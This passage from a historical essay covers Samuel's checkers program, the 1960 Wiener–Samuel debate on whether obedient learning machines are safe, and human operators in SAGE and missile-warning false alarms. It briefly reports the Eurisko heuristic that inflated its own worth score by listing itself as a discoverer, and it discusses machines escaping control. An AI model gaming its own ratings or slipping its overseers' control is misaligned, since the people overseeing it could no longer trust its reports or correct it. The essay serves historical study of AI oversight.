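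This statement clearly distinguishes doing well on a measure from doing the job the measure was meant to represent. But piece advantage is itself such a measure. A checkers player with more pieces can still lose by running out of legal moves, and a good player sometimes gives up a man to win two later. The program could handle a sacrifice if the gain came within its look-ahead. Beyond that, it depended on an assumption Samuel said he always made, that reducing the opponent's pieces relative to the program's was an advantage. This is a good assumption in checkers, and a person who knows the game can tell when it fails.

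Samuel treated his other restrictions differently. He would have gladly dropped the list of 38 terms if the program could have invented its own. But he could not drop the fixed term without losing the task, even with more memory or a faster computer, which makes it a deliberate limit rather than one forced by the hardware. He imposed it to make the program learn checkers, and he does not claim in his paper that it made the program safe.

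### Keeping the learning stable

Fixing the goal did not ensure that the program would get better at reaching it. Samuel compared the learning to a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks. A program on a lesser peak can get stuck, because every small change makes it worse. So when Alpha had three black marks, the program made what he called a "fairly drastic and arbitrary change" and cut the weight of the leading term to zero. The leading term must have meant the heaviest of the learned terms, since learning never altered the weight of piece advantage. If that change failed, Samuel could still reset the learning by hand.

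Samuel also took precautions against oscillation. At first the program compared its new score with one calculated before the latest change to the weights. Part of delta therefore reflected the change in the formula rather than anything on the board, and the weights swung back and forth. Samuel likened this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. He fixed this by having the program recalculate the saved score after every correction. The program also ignored any delta below a minimum size.

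The first trial of generalization consisted of 28 games of self-play, starting with sixteen arbitrarily chosen terms of equal weight.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Samuel's report of the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Steadily improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

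Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. It did worst in the last seven games, when the play was at its best. Beta inherited Alpha's improvements, so Alpha's opponent was getting stronger too. The instability of the weights was more worrying. At least 20 different terms ranked first at one time or another, and two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed. Samuel found the learning surprisingly fast, but "quite erratic and none too stable".

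He traced the trouble to four faults and changed the program to deal with each:

- Bad moves by the opponent misled the program. They produced a positive delta that Alpha's formula had done nothing to earn, so Samuel made the corrections for a positive delta smaller and more selective.
- New terms came in too often and became dominant on too little evidence. He cut the rate from one every eight moves to one every 32.
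- Credit went to the positions from which a spectacular move was possible, when it belonged to earlier positions where the groundwork had been laid. He let the comparison stretch back over more moves until delta was large enough to count.
- A lucky win could pass a bad formula on to Beta. He now required Alpha to win a majority of games first.

In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. The program now seemed extremely stable, though perhaps slower to learn at first. After 13 or 14 games, it corrected many terms that had started with the wrong sign. Samuel did not allow this kind of correction for piece advantage, where reversing the sign would change the program's goal and not just how it tried to win.

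Samuel acknowledged that the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Beta adopted Alpha's formula less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the adoption procedure for some of the tests. An opponent that isn't improving is easier to beat, so some of Alpha's better record may have come from the error. The mistake did no harm, but it shows that a safeguard in the code, in this case the rule for deciding when Beta should change, can stop working while the program still appears to play sensibly.

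After the second series, Samuel still cautioned that there had been too few games to show "unambiguously that the learning procedure is completely stable", or that it would necessarily find the best terms and weights. In a note added in proof, he reported that further games had confirmed the general stabilisation. After 28 games the program still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner, although it usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead.

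Samuel's 1959 paper uses the words "danger" and "dangerous" for the risk that the program would learn badly. He called it dangerous to compare scores across too many moves, mentioned a danger of crediting the wrong position, and wanted to avoid the danger of Beta adopting a formula after a chance win. He discussed harm outside the game the following year, in his exchange with Wiener.

### How well it played, and what Samuel thought later

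Samuel's most striking claim in the paper was that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer after eight to ten hours of machine play. He didn't consider himself a good player, so the standard was modest, but the result meant that a designer could keep control of a program's goal without being able to match its play.

The program's reputation soon exceeded its ability. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a much less favourable assessment by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose own program, Chinook, later analysed the game. Nealey was not then a state champion, and he lost after an elementary mistake in a drawn position. Samuel's program later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played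 four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

Nealey, who played against the program, thought that by keeping to its instructions it might find moves that a gifted and imaginative person never would. He praised its narrowness as an advantage in play, calling its complete lack of imagination its "most formidable strength".

Eight years after the first paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* listed five glaring defects in the earlier work: the machine had no effective procedure for generating new terms, it assumed that features could simply be added together, it learned slowly, its methods for cutting down the search were weak, and it had no lasting strategy. Samuel had made some progress on all but the first. People still wrote the list of features, and he thought it suffered from their failings. He was not a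 very good player himself, and the experts he consulted, some of them the best in the world, could hardly put their knowledge into words.

His main innovation was the signature table. The program now looked up combinations of features in a table, so a feature could be valuable in one setting and worthless in another. Previously, it had multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The program learned the table's values from published master games, and Samuel found that the new method ranked the book's move first or second 64 per cent of the time. In self-play, Alpha had corrected its formula by looking further ahead, whereas in book learning the program took a master's move as the right answer. Samuel set the standard in both cases. He concluded that a program that could generate its own features "remains as far in the future as it seemed to be in 1959".

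Samuel became less satisfied with the work over time. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he admitted that his hopes for signature tables "were never realized". Even players below master level had discovered the program's weaknesses and learned to steer it into positions where it did very badly. He now thought the fact that the program improved at all was "more a triumph of brute speed" than evidence that the procedure had any essential merit.

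By 1959 Samuel had consistently resisted giving the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play, because he was studying learning. In the epilogue he regretted never having given it the reasoning of experts. Masters had always struggled to justify the moves they chose, so he proposed asking them instead why the moves they rejected were bad. He criticized how well the program had learned, but did not return there to the instability of the early tests or suggest that the program had ever pursued the wrong goal. The people who beat it had found faults in its judgement, which a fixed goal does not correct.

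### The Perceptron and Eurisko

Samuel had passed over randomly connected networks in favour of his narrower design. The best known of these networks was the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had described in 1958 as a model of how the brain stores and organises information. Samuel thought such networks were a long way from practical use, because the ones people could then build or simulate were so much smaller than those in animals. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had once compared the digital computer to the nervous system of a flatworm. Samuel wrote that extending this comparison to random networks would be "unfair to the worm", because its nervous system is quite highly organised.

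The narrower design also made the goal much easier to find. Anyone reading Samuel's program could find the instructions that computed piece advantage and check their sign. In a network trained by reward and punishment, a person still sets the goal by deciding what to reward, but no single term in the finished network has to correspond to it. One would mostly have to watch what such a machine does to find out what it has learned to pursue.

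Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, loosened a different restriction. It searched for useful new heuristics as well as new concepts, and it could examine and modify its own heuristics. Each heuristic had a number recording its worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. According to an often repeated story, the worth of one new heuristic rose almost to the maximum. Lenat investigated and found that the heuristic had been adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

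Samuel's Alpha could change its weights and swap terms, but it could not alter the value of a captured piece or the separate part of the program that decided who had won. Eurisko's rules reportedly had access to the code that rated them, so they could also reach any ordinary safeguard Lenat added. He is said to have settled on a small core of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. If that is right, Lenat had to deliberately add a separation that Samuel's program had from the start because its learning could change so little.

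## Wiener and Samuel on whether an obedient machine is safe

Learning could not change the goal Samuel gave his checkers program, so the program was obedient in at least that sense. In 1960 Samuel and the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in the journal *Science* about whether this kind of obedience makes a machine safe.

Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, drafted an essay about automatic machines for the *New York Times* in 1949 at an editor's request. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor turned down the first draft and later asked him to merge it with the second, but Wiener declined. He wrote in the essay that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He also warned, in a passage reproduced by Vice, that each degree of independence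 people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". These two worries are hard to reconcile, because a machine that does exactly what people ask isn't defying anyone. Both came up again in 1960, and Samuel answered the fear of defiance much better than the fear of literal obedience.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener gave a lecture on 27 December 1959 in Chicago, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* printed an adapted version on 6 May 1960. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from a belief that he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could interrupt it or change its policy whenever they liked. Wiener rejected the belief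 entirely, on three grounds:

1. Machines that learn show originality, so their designers cannot foresee everything they will do.
2. Machines act faster than people can understand them, so people may not intervene in time.
3. Machines pursue their purpose as stated, even if the statement is a poor match for what people want.

Wiener's evidence that machines could be original came from games. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to features such as pieces and mobility, and an opponent soon finds its play rigid. A learning machine reviews past games and changes the weights, so a trick that once beat it may stop working. Wiener compared this to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes, and so on. Choosing a move belongs to the lowest level, and choosing a policy for moves belongs to the next. Engineers had already built very successful machines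 of the lowest type and were starting on the second. He saw no specific limit to how many levels machines could reach, though he thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time.

Wiener pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, checkers machines could beat the person who programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

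Wiener granted that people might always be able, in principle, to work out what a machine was doing. But they might take longer to work it out than the machine took to do it, and their criticism would then come too late to be useful, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. This could happen even if the machine were no more intelligent than people, as long as it was faster at the task.

Wiener added that people need to know when to stop a machine, as well as being able to stop it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his body. An operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing is in a similar position. Wiener also used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly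 drowns before his master returns. He remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

### The bottle factory and the war game

Wiener's plainest example of a purpose taken literally was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

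For example, suppose a bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10, and customers buy at most 60,000 a day.

| Bottles made per day | Bottles sold per day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 40,000 | $1,600 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | $0 |
| 120,000 | 60,000 | −$1,200 |

Making more bottles also makes more money until output reaches 60,000 a day, so an owner who had only seen the factory produce less than that would have no reason to doubt his instructions. The mistake becomes apparent only when output goes higher. Wiener generalized the point a few years later, writing that technical limitations had kept people's incomplete statements of purpose relatively harmless.

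The factory also keeps to its task, since it makes only bottles. Restricting it to that task would not save the owner, because making bottles is what ruins him. The example doesn't depend much on speed either. Six months is plenty of time to turn off a factory, but the owner leaves it on because he doesn't know that he should turn it off.

Wiener's more serious case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and that simpler automatic machines were probably already in use in this field. A learning machine could not train on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well choose a policy that won "a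 nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

Wiener found the same pattern in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. He advised that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

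Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also wants him to obey, and Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. As machines operated at higher levels, he thought, they would come closer to dominating people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted.

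Wiener compared the machine to an enslaved Greek philosopher, but the philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get any. The comparison invited Samuel's reply and adds little to the bottle factory argument, in which the factory ruins its owner because it is completely subservient.

### Samuel's reply

*Science* published Samuel's reply on 16 September 1960, under Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. His central argument, as extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, is that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions the machine seems to have are ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer also specified.

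This describes Samuel's own program well. If the program learned to prefer a particular square, that preference would be a subsidiary intention in his sense.

Samuel did not deny that people need to put the right purpose into a machine. He compared this to setting a household thermostat before going to bed. The sleeper has to choose the right temperature, but he need not fear that the furnace controls will decide on a different one. The comparison works well against the slave argument. In making it, Samuel also conceded Wiener's point about literal purposes, but he treated it as a matter of ordinary care. That is reasonable for a thermostat, where the purpose is a single number and the sleeper knows which one he wants, but nobody had a comparable number for what a country wants from a war.

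Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed with him about the machine's will must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He clearly expected readers to reject both, but some of his colleagues would have accepted something close to the second. Burck reported that Newell and Simon considered a person no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterward. If they were right, showing that someone had programmed a machine would not by itself show that it had no purposes of its own. Samuel would have needed to identify some further difference between people and programs. A checkers program differed from people in many ways, but he meant his argument to cover future machines as well.

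The newspapers treated this as a dispute about whether machines would take over, although one of the threats under discussion involved unsold bottles. Freethink reproduces a 1960 headline, "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World", and says the coverage presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

The idea that a machine gives out only what people have put in was over a century old. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

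Alan Turing called this idea Lady Lovelace's objection in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He was answering it as an argument that machines cannot think, whereas Samuel used it ten years later as a reason not to fear them.

Turing considered a version of the objection in which a machine can never surprise people. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection depended on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. Later in the paper he said that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it but could still predict its behavior to some extent.

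Turing's answer depends on distinguishing two meanings of "put in". It can mean that the program and data determine the output, or that the programmer knew what the output would be. The Logic Theorist's axioms and rules determined its shorter proof of a theorem in *Principia*, but its designers did not know about the proof until the program found it. Samuel's statement is true in the first sense. To reassure people about safety, it would also have to be true in the second, because a programmer can rule out only the harmful results he foresees.

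Wiener made this distinction himself in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book from 1964. He accepted that the designer had, in one sense, built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had explicitly foreseen all the machine's new habits, he should have beaten it easily, yet it beat him fairly consistently for a long time.

Later the same year, Burck reported Samuel's explanation for those defeats. Samuel said the machine used no technique unknown to people, and won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This explanation supports Wiener's point, perhaps more than Samuel intended, because a programmer who cannot do the calculation himself cannot foresee its result. Wiener wrote that Samuel learned to beat the program after some instruction and practice, but according to Burck it was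 still consistently beating Samuel in October 1964.

### The reversed sign as a test

One way to test both arguments is to suppose that Samuel had accidentally given the piece-advantage term in his program the wrong sign, so that the program learned to play give-away checkers.

Samuel's account of where the goal came from would still be correct. The program would have no will and would not be rebelling against him. Its habit of exposing its men would be a subsidiary intention, derived under his rules from the sign he entered, so his own instruction would be the cause of the bad play.

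However, he had not intended to enter that instruction. Samuel wrote of the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", without distinguishing what someone intends from what he specifies. When the two differ, an obedient machine follows the specification and so repeats the mistake in every game. This was Wiener's point about literal purposes, and it applies even if the machine is not original and resists no one.

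Samuel can be right about where a machine's goal comes from, and Wiener can still be right that pursuing that goal may do harm. Showing that a machine has no will of its own rules out rebellion, but it does not show that the machine's goal is safe to pursue.

The checkers example also shows that a wrong purpose is dangerous only when the machine is good at pursuing it, can affect something people value, and is hard to interrupt in time. Wiener's war machine would meet all three conditions, but Samuel's program met only the first, and only at checkers. With the wrong goal, the worst it could do was lose, since it controlled only some lights and a printer. People would notice the mistake within a game or two and could turn the program off without hurrying.

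Wiener accepted that games were a special case. In *God and Golem*, he observed that a checkers or chess player may be very unsure how to win but has no doubt about whether he has won. The rules define success, which is why Samuel could deal with the problem by fixing one sign. Where people lack a clear criterion of success, as in translation, someone has to invent one, and it may be wrong. Samuel's success with checkers was therefore weak evidence about war or business.

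### Where Wiener overstated his case

Several of Wiener's claims about existing programs were too generous. He wrote in 1960 that learning machines played "a fair amateur game at chess". According to Burck, Samuel estimated in 1964 that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. By then Wiener himself called such programs "comparatively poor things" that very seldom reached the level of a competent amateur game. But he still thought the checkers machine might begin to approach master level with a little more work on the endgame. Its defeats in 1966 did not support that hope.

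Wiener's account of the learning was also imprecise. He described a machine that stops between games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses, whereas Samuel's program mostly adjusted its weights during play.

Samuel could not predict the checkers program's moves, and for a time he could not beat it, but he could still stop it, reset its learning, edit its list of features and decide what counted as winning. It was therefore also misleading to say that the program had escaped its maker's completely effective control. Losing the ability to predict a machine need not mean losing control of it. A casino owner, for example, controls a roulette wheel well enough without being able to predict it. Prediction starts to matter when an unforeseen move can do damage before anyone reacts, as Wiener feared it would in war.

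These exaggerations weaken his evidence for originality but not his bottle factory example, because the factory would bankrupt its owner even if it learned nothing.

### Wiener in 1964: fail-safe devices and human critics

In *God and Golem* Wiener discussed fail-safe devices, a precaution then in fashion. Such a device makes a breakdown harmless but does not prevent it. A failing pump, for example, empties itself of water when it might otherwise explode. Wiener considered this legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised, because nobody knows which way to make the device fail. He concluded that fail-safe techniques might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but were not "a sufficient precaution".

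That is one of the most direct answers from the period to the question of whether technical safeguards were enough, although Wiener was not discussing task restriction. Unlike a fail-safe device, a list of permitted operations also excludes actions whose dangers nobody has thought of, but it would still allow the factory to make one more bottle.

Wiener preferred to keep a person involved while the machine was working. He wrote that when people get what they want, they usually do so by comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. If designers build this process into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, a catastrophe becomes much more likely. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile to steer itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over.

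His most detailed proposal concerned translation. He did not believe that linguists could write a complete set of rules for a good translation, so a machine would have no reliable criterion to learn from. In one test, a machine would translate an English text into Danish, a second, independent machine would translate it back, and an English speaker would judge whether the result was recognisably equivalent to the original. He described this test as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. He thought the best hope of a reasonably satisfactory system was to pair the machine with an expert translator. The machine could offer several versions of a sentence, and the translator would choose among them and correct the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil.

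He applied the same reasoning to medicine. A machine might pick out facts for a doctor to use in a diagnosis, but it did not need to complete the diagnosis without the doctor. He expected that a machine working from a fixed policy that no doctor reviewed would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths.

These are versions of human approval, which requires someone competent to give it. Wiener thought that learning machines with a human expert as judge would have many more uses than purely mechanical ones. But this remedy was least available for nuclear war, the case that worried him most. He pointed out that nuclear war has no experts, because nobody has experienced a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons.

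In February 1964, a month before his death, Wiener gave U.S. News & World Report an interview, published as *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, in which he put most of the blame on people. He said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", and that if people were not smarter than their machines, the outcome would be suicide, not assassination. He estimated that people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases. Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he answered "If we let them", and added that they obviously would not do so unless people created a setup that allowed it. He thought people should stop asking for machines to tell them when to push the button, and instead build machines that showed them what would happen if they pushed it, and when not to.

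The same issue quoted Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. He compared a computer to a knife, which people use for eating but an irresponsible person can use as a weapon. The comparison fits deliberate misuse, but the owner of the bottle factory was not trying to hurt anyone.

By 1964 Wiener was mostly describing people who ask a machine for the wrong thing and then stop paying attention. Very little in the interview depends on the machine having a will.

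### Samuel from 1962 to 1981

Samuel (1962) kept to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a social science journal, where he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He also predicted that it would reduce technological unemployment, a separate fear that Wiener shared.

Samuel went into more detail for *Fortune* in 1964. Burck reported that he expected programs to modify their own rules, and the way they modified them, and expected one machine to design and build a more powerful one. This did not trouble Samuel, because he thought a machine could do such things only after a person had shown it how, and that person would have to understand the process even better. He concluded that people would necessarily stay in control.

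He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. In theory, the techniques behind self-adjusting networks like the Perceptron could lead to one. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's interconnections was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck cited others' estimate that duplicating the brain's parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. At those prices, Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10 billion, a hundred million times less.

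The exception matters more than Samuel's odds suggest, because his whole argument rests on a programmer who specifies the rules, and nobody specifies the connections in a randomly wired network. The builders of such a machine could lose track of how it worked even if it were not a copy of the brain. Samuel answered that people could build better artificial brains only as they came to understand thinking, and that their control would grow with their understanding. This assumes that understanding comes before the machine, or at least with it. Wiener had argued in 1960 that people's understanding must keep pace with the machine's performance to prevent disasters, and he did not think this would happen by itself.

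Samuel returned to Wiener in 1981, when the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected papers, asked him to comment on an article from the early 1950s in which Wiener had been fairly relaxed about automation. In his draft of 3 March, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel 1981), Samuel called that article level-headed and contrasted it with the one in *Science*. He wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

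A file from the next day, Samuel (1981), contains a covering letter and several versions of the comments. Samuel told Masani that it was hard to write a satisfactory review when he disagreed with Wiener so much. In one version he complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. In another he suggested that recent progress in making circuits smaller would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession. That suggestion fits poorly with the claim that events had shown Wiener's fears to be unjustified. Samuel mentions the 1960 article only in passing in these drafts, and he wrote a separate comment on it for the same edition.

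Samuel made a few changes to the main text between the two drafts. On 3 March he wrote that Wiener had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones. On 4 March he dropped this and said that many of the difficulties remained. Both drafts quoted Wiener's statement that the machine's dangers came not from an independent will but from its being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In the second, Samuel added that computers had become much more complex since then but that the conclusion was "still valid". He meant this as support for Wiener's earlier, calmer view, but the owner of the bottle factory could also have blamed human shortcomings rather than an independent will in his machine.

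## Air defence computers and the human operator

Wiener wanted a competent person to stay involved while a machine worked. The American air defence system SAGE already had such people in 1958, two years before his article in *Science*. Its computers tracked aircraft and guided interceptors toward them, while officers at consoles decided which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to send against them.

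SAGE was not an AI program, because it did not use heuristics to search for solutions or learn from experience. But a mistake in SAGE could send an armed aircraft after the wrong target. Human approval, and the time available for it, therefore mattered much more than in Samuel's program, where a bad move could lose a game of checkers.

### Why the Air Force wanted automation

According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), the earlier system relied entirely on people to detect, evaluate and intercept an attack, and faster aircraft and missiles had made it inadequate. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, an Air Force history, records claims that the radar network the Air Force was building at the end of 1950 could at best stop 5 to 30 per cent of attacking bombers.

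An MIT-administered study concluded in 1951 that digital computers would be important in air defence. In October 1953, two months after news of a Soviet thermonuclear explosion, the National Security Council approved automating data handling. The planned system was named SAGE, for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in 1954. The Air Force declared SAGE's first sector, New York, operational on 26 June 1958.

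Most of the arguments McMullen describes were about whether SAGE would stop enough bombers to justify its cost. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in 1953 that a defence that stopped 25 per cent of attackers was highly capable, and he preferred to spend the money on American bombers. By late 1956 some people in the Air Force wanted to slow construction because the first computers could follow only about 100 aircraft at once instead of the specified 400.

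### From radar echo to interceptor

*Sage*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three engineers who worked on the air defence system, describes how it operated. The plan was for about thirty direction centres across the country, each responsible for an area called a sector. The Boston sector ran from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea. Each centre had a computing system with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and a program of 75,000 instructions, and more than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen worked with it.

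| Step | What the computer did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data in | Received coded data from search radars over telephone lines | Entered information that arrived by voice telephone |
| Tracks formed | Put the data on one map and calculated each aircraft's position and velocity | Looked for patterns on the displays |
| Tracks identified | Processed flight plans of expected friendly aircraft | Decided whose aircraft it was |
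| Interceptors assigned | Displayed the state of the weapons and the predicted interception points | Decided which weapons to commit |
| Guidance sent | Calculated guidance and transmitted it to interceptors and missiles | Relayed some instructions by telephone or radio |

Suppose an airliner approaches Boston from the sea, well off its planned route. The radars send its position to the direction centre, where the computer combines their reports into a track. An operator cannot match the track to a flight plan and has to decide whether it is hostile. If an officer sends a fighter, the computer works out where the two aircraft can meet and transmits guidance, and the fighter pilot can look at the airliner before acting. A missile has no pilot, so the officer's decision to commit it may be the last human judgement.

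The operators worked at screens that the computer redrew every two and a half seconds. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, they could ask for information about an aircraft and use a light gun, a hand-held pointer, to assign it an identification number. They gave the computer instructions through a keyboard. The computer also checked the operators' actions, and some consoles had a second, smaller screen that could show an operator why it had rejected his.

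Everett and colleagues wrote that the most important reason for having operators was to make tactical judgements, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. Popular accounts gave the computer more of this work. According to Popular Electronics' *SAGE Defense Operation* (1956), SAGE itself determined the best assignment of weapons and then directed them until the attacker went down.

This division of work probably explains the "semi-automatic" in the name. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) also used the word in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, but for systems whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving people to do the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate.

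If Licklider was right about such systems, their designers would remove the operator as soon as they could automate his job. Everett and colleagues thought people were better than computers at some tasks, but part of their argument depended on the limits of computers at the time, since they compared human pattern recognition with that of "our present computers". They explained the operators' role in terms of what people did well, and did not describe it as a safeguard against the computer.

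In practice, the operators at the consoles were the main safeguard against errors. SAGE had a narrow task but little containment, because it existed to affect things outside the building. Shutdown was also of little help, because it could have left a sector undefended. The designers treated uninterrupted operation as a requirement they could not compromise, and they gave each centre two identical computers to ensure it. The operators could judge only what they saw, most of which had already gone through the computer.

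### The Moon over Thule

By the time SAGE became fully operational in 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, which made human approval harder. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour needs half an hour to cover 300 miles, and a fighter pilot can go and look at it. A missile could fly from the Soviet Union to the United States in little more than half an hour, and the officers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, could check it only with their instruments.

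The first site in a new chain of missile-warning radars was at Thule in Greenland. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, another Air Force history, says planners expected a missile to take 33 to 46 minutes to arrive and wanted at least 15 minutes' warning. Each of Thule's four radars sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. When an object passed through them, the computer could estimate its path and predict where it would land.

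On 5 October 1960, days after the site began initial operation, the Moon rose into the lower beam and triggered alarm level five at NORAD, then the highest level. Missiles on their way to North America should also have produced predictions of impact, but none followed, and NORAD personnel treated the alarm as false.

The Moon reached the upper beam 20 minutes after the lower one. A missile could hardly have taken so long, so the delay was another clue, though Ray does not say that anyone used it. An officer with only 15 minutes' warning could not have waited for it.

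Thule also lacked the three tracking radars originally planned for it, which were meant to reduce false alarms as well as follow missiles. A spending limit had removed them from the first phase of construction. Work on a single tracking radar began that same October, and testing continued until December 1961.

Other accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. In Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, bombers stand ready on the runways when a telephone call wakes the engineer Brainerd Holmes at home. He realises that the radar pulses have travelled to the Moon and back in 2.6 seconds. Ray mentions neither the percentage nor the call. As an Air Force historian, he may have preferred a calm version, but his history was classified and so had little to do with reassuring the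 public. His history also identifies the evidence that persuaded NORAD, so it is more useful for judging the operators.

Engineers then made a permanent change that kept echoes from the Moon out of the computer. Vehicles near the radar reflectors, test equipment and satellites also caused false alarms. The engineers fitted suppression kits to the vehicles, confined the test equipment to screened rooms and, in July 1961, modified the system to deal with satellites.

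In 1957 the Air Force had required a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but the Moon evidently still caused one. Wiener saw a similar weakness in fail-safe devices, which protect only against dangers that people already understand. Each technical fix at Thule dealt with one known cause of false alarms, and the people at the displays had to handle any that were not yet known.

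### A simulated attack, November 1979

By the late 1970s the United States had satellites that could detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars that could track the missile in flight. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive, but less if the missiles came from submarines. The warnings went to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and two military command centres, one of them in the Pentagon.

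Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described how these posts evaluated a warning. The two senators investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They found three levels of conference, each involving more senior people:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers examined the data, and the commander of NORAD judged whether there was a threat.
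- A threat assessment conference brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could also take early steps to protect American forces.
- A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Nobody had ever called one.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about two a week. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. A decaying rocket body and a set of Soviet training launches caused two of these alarms, and faults in the warning system caused the other two.

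The first of these faults occurred on 9 November 1979, when someone fed simulated data into NORAD's working computer system by mistake and the system showed a mass raid. Hart and Goldwater record the cause and the conference that followed, but they do not say which evidence showed that the alarm was false or how long this took. If the raid had been real, the officers would have had at most about half an hour.

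*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes the remedy. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility with equivalent computers so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. This was a form of containment, since engineers could still simulate an attack but the simulation could no longer reach the screens of people who might act on it.

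### The faulty chip, June 1980

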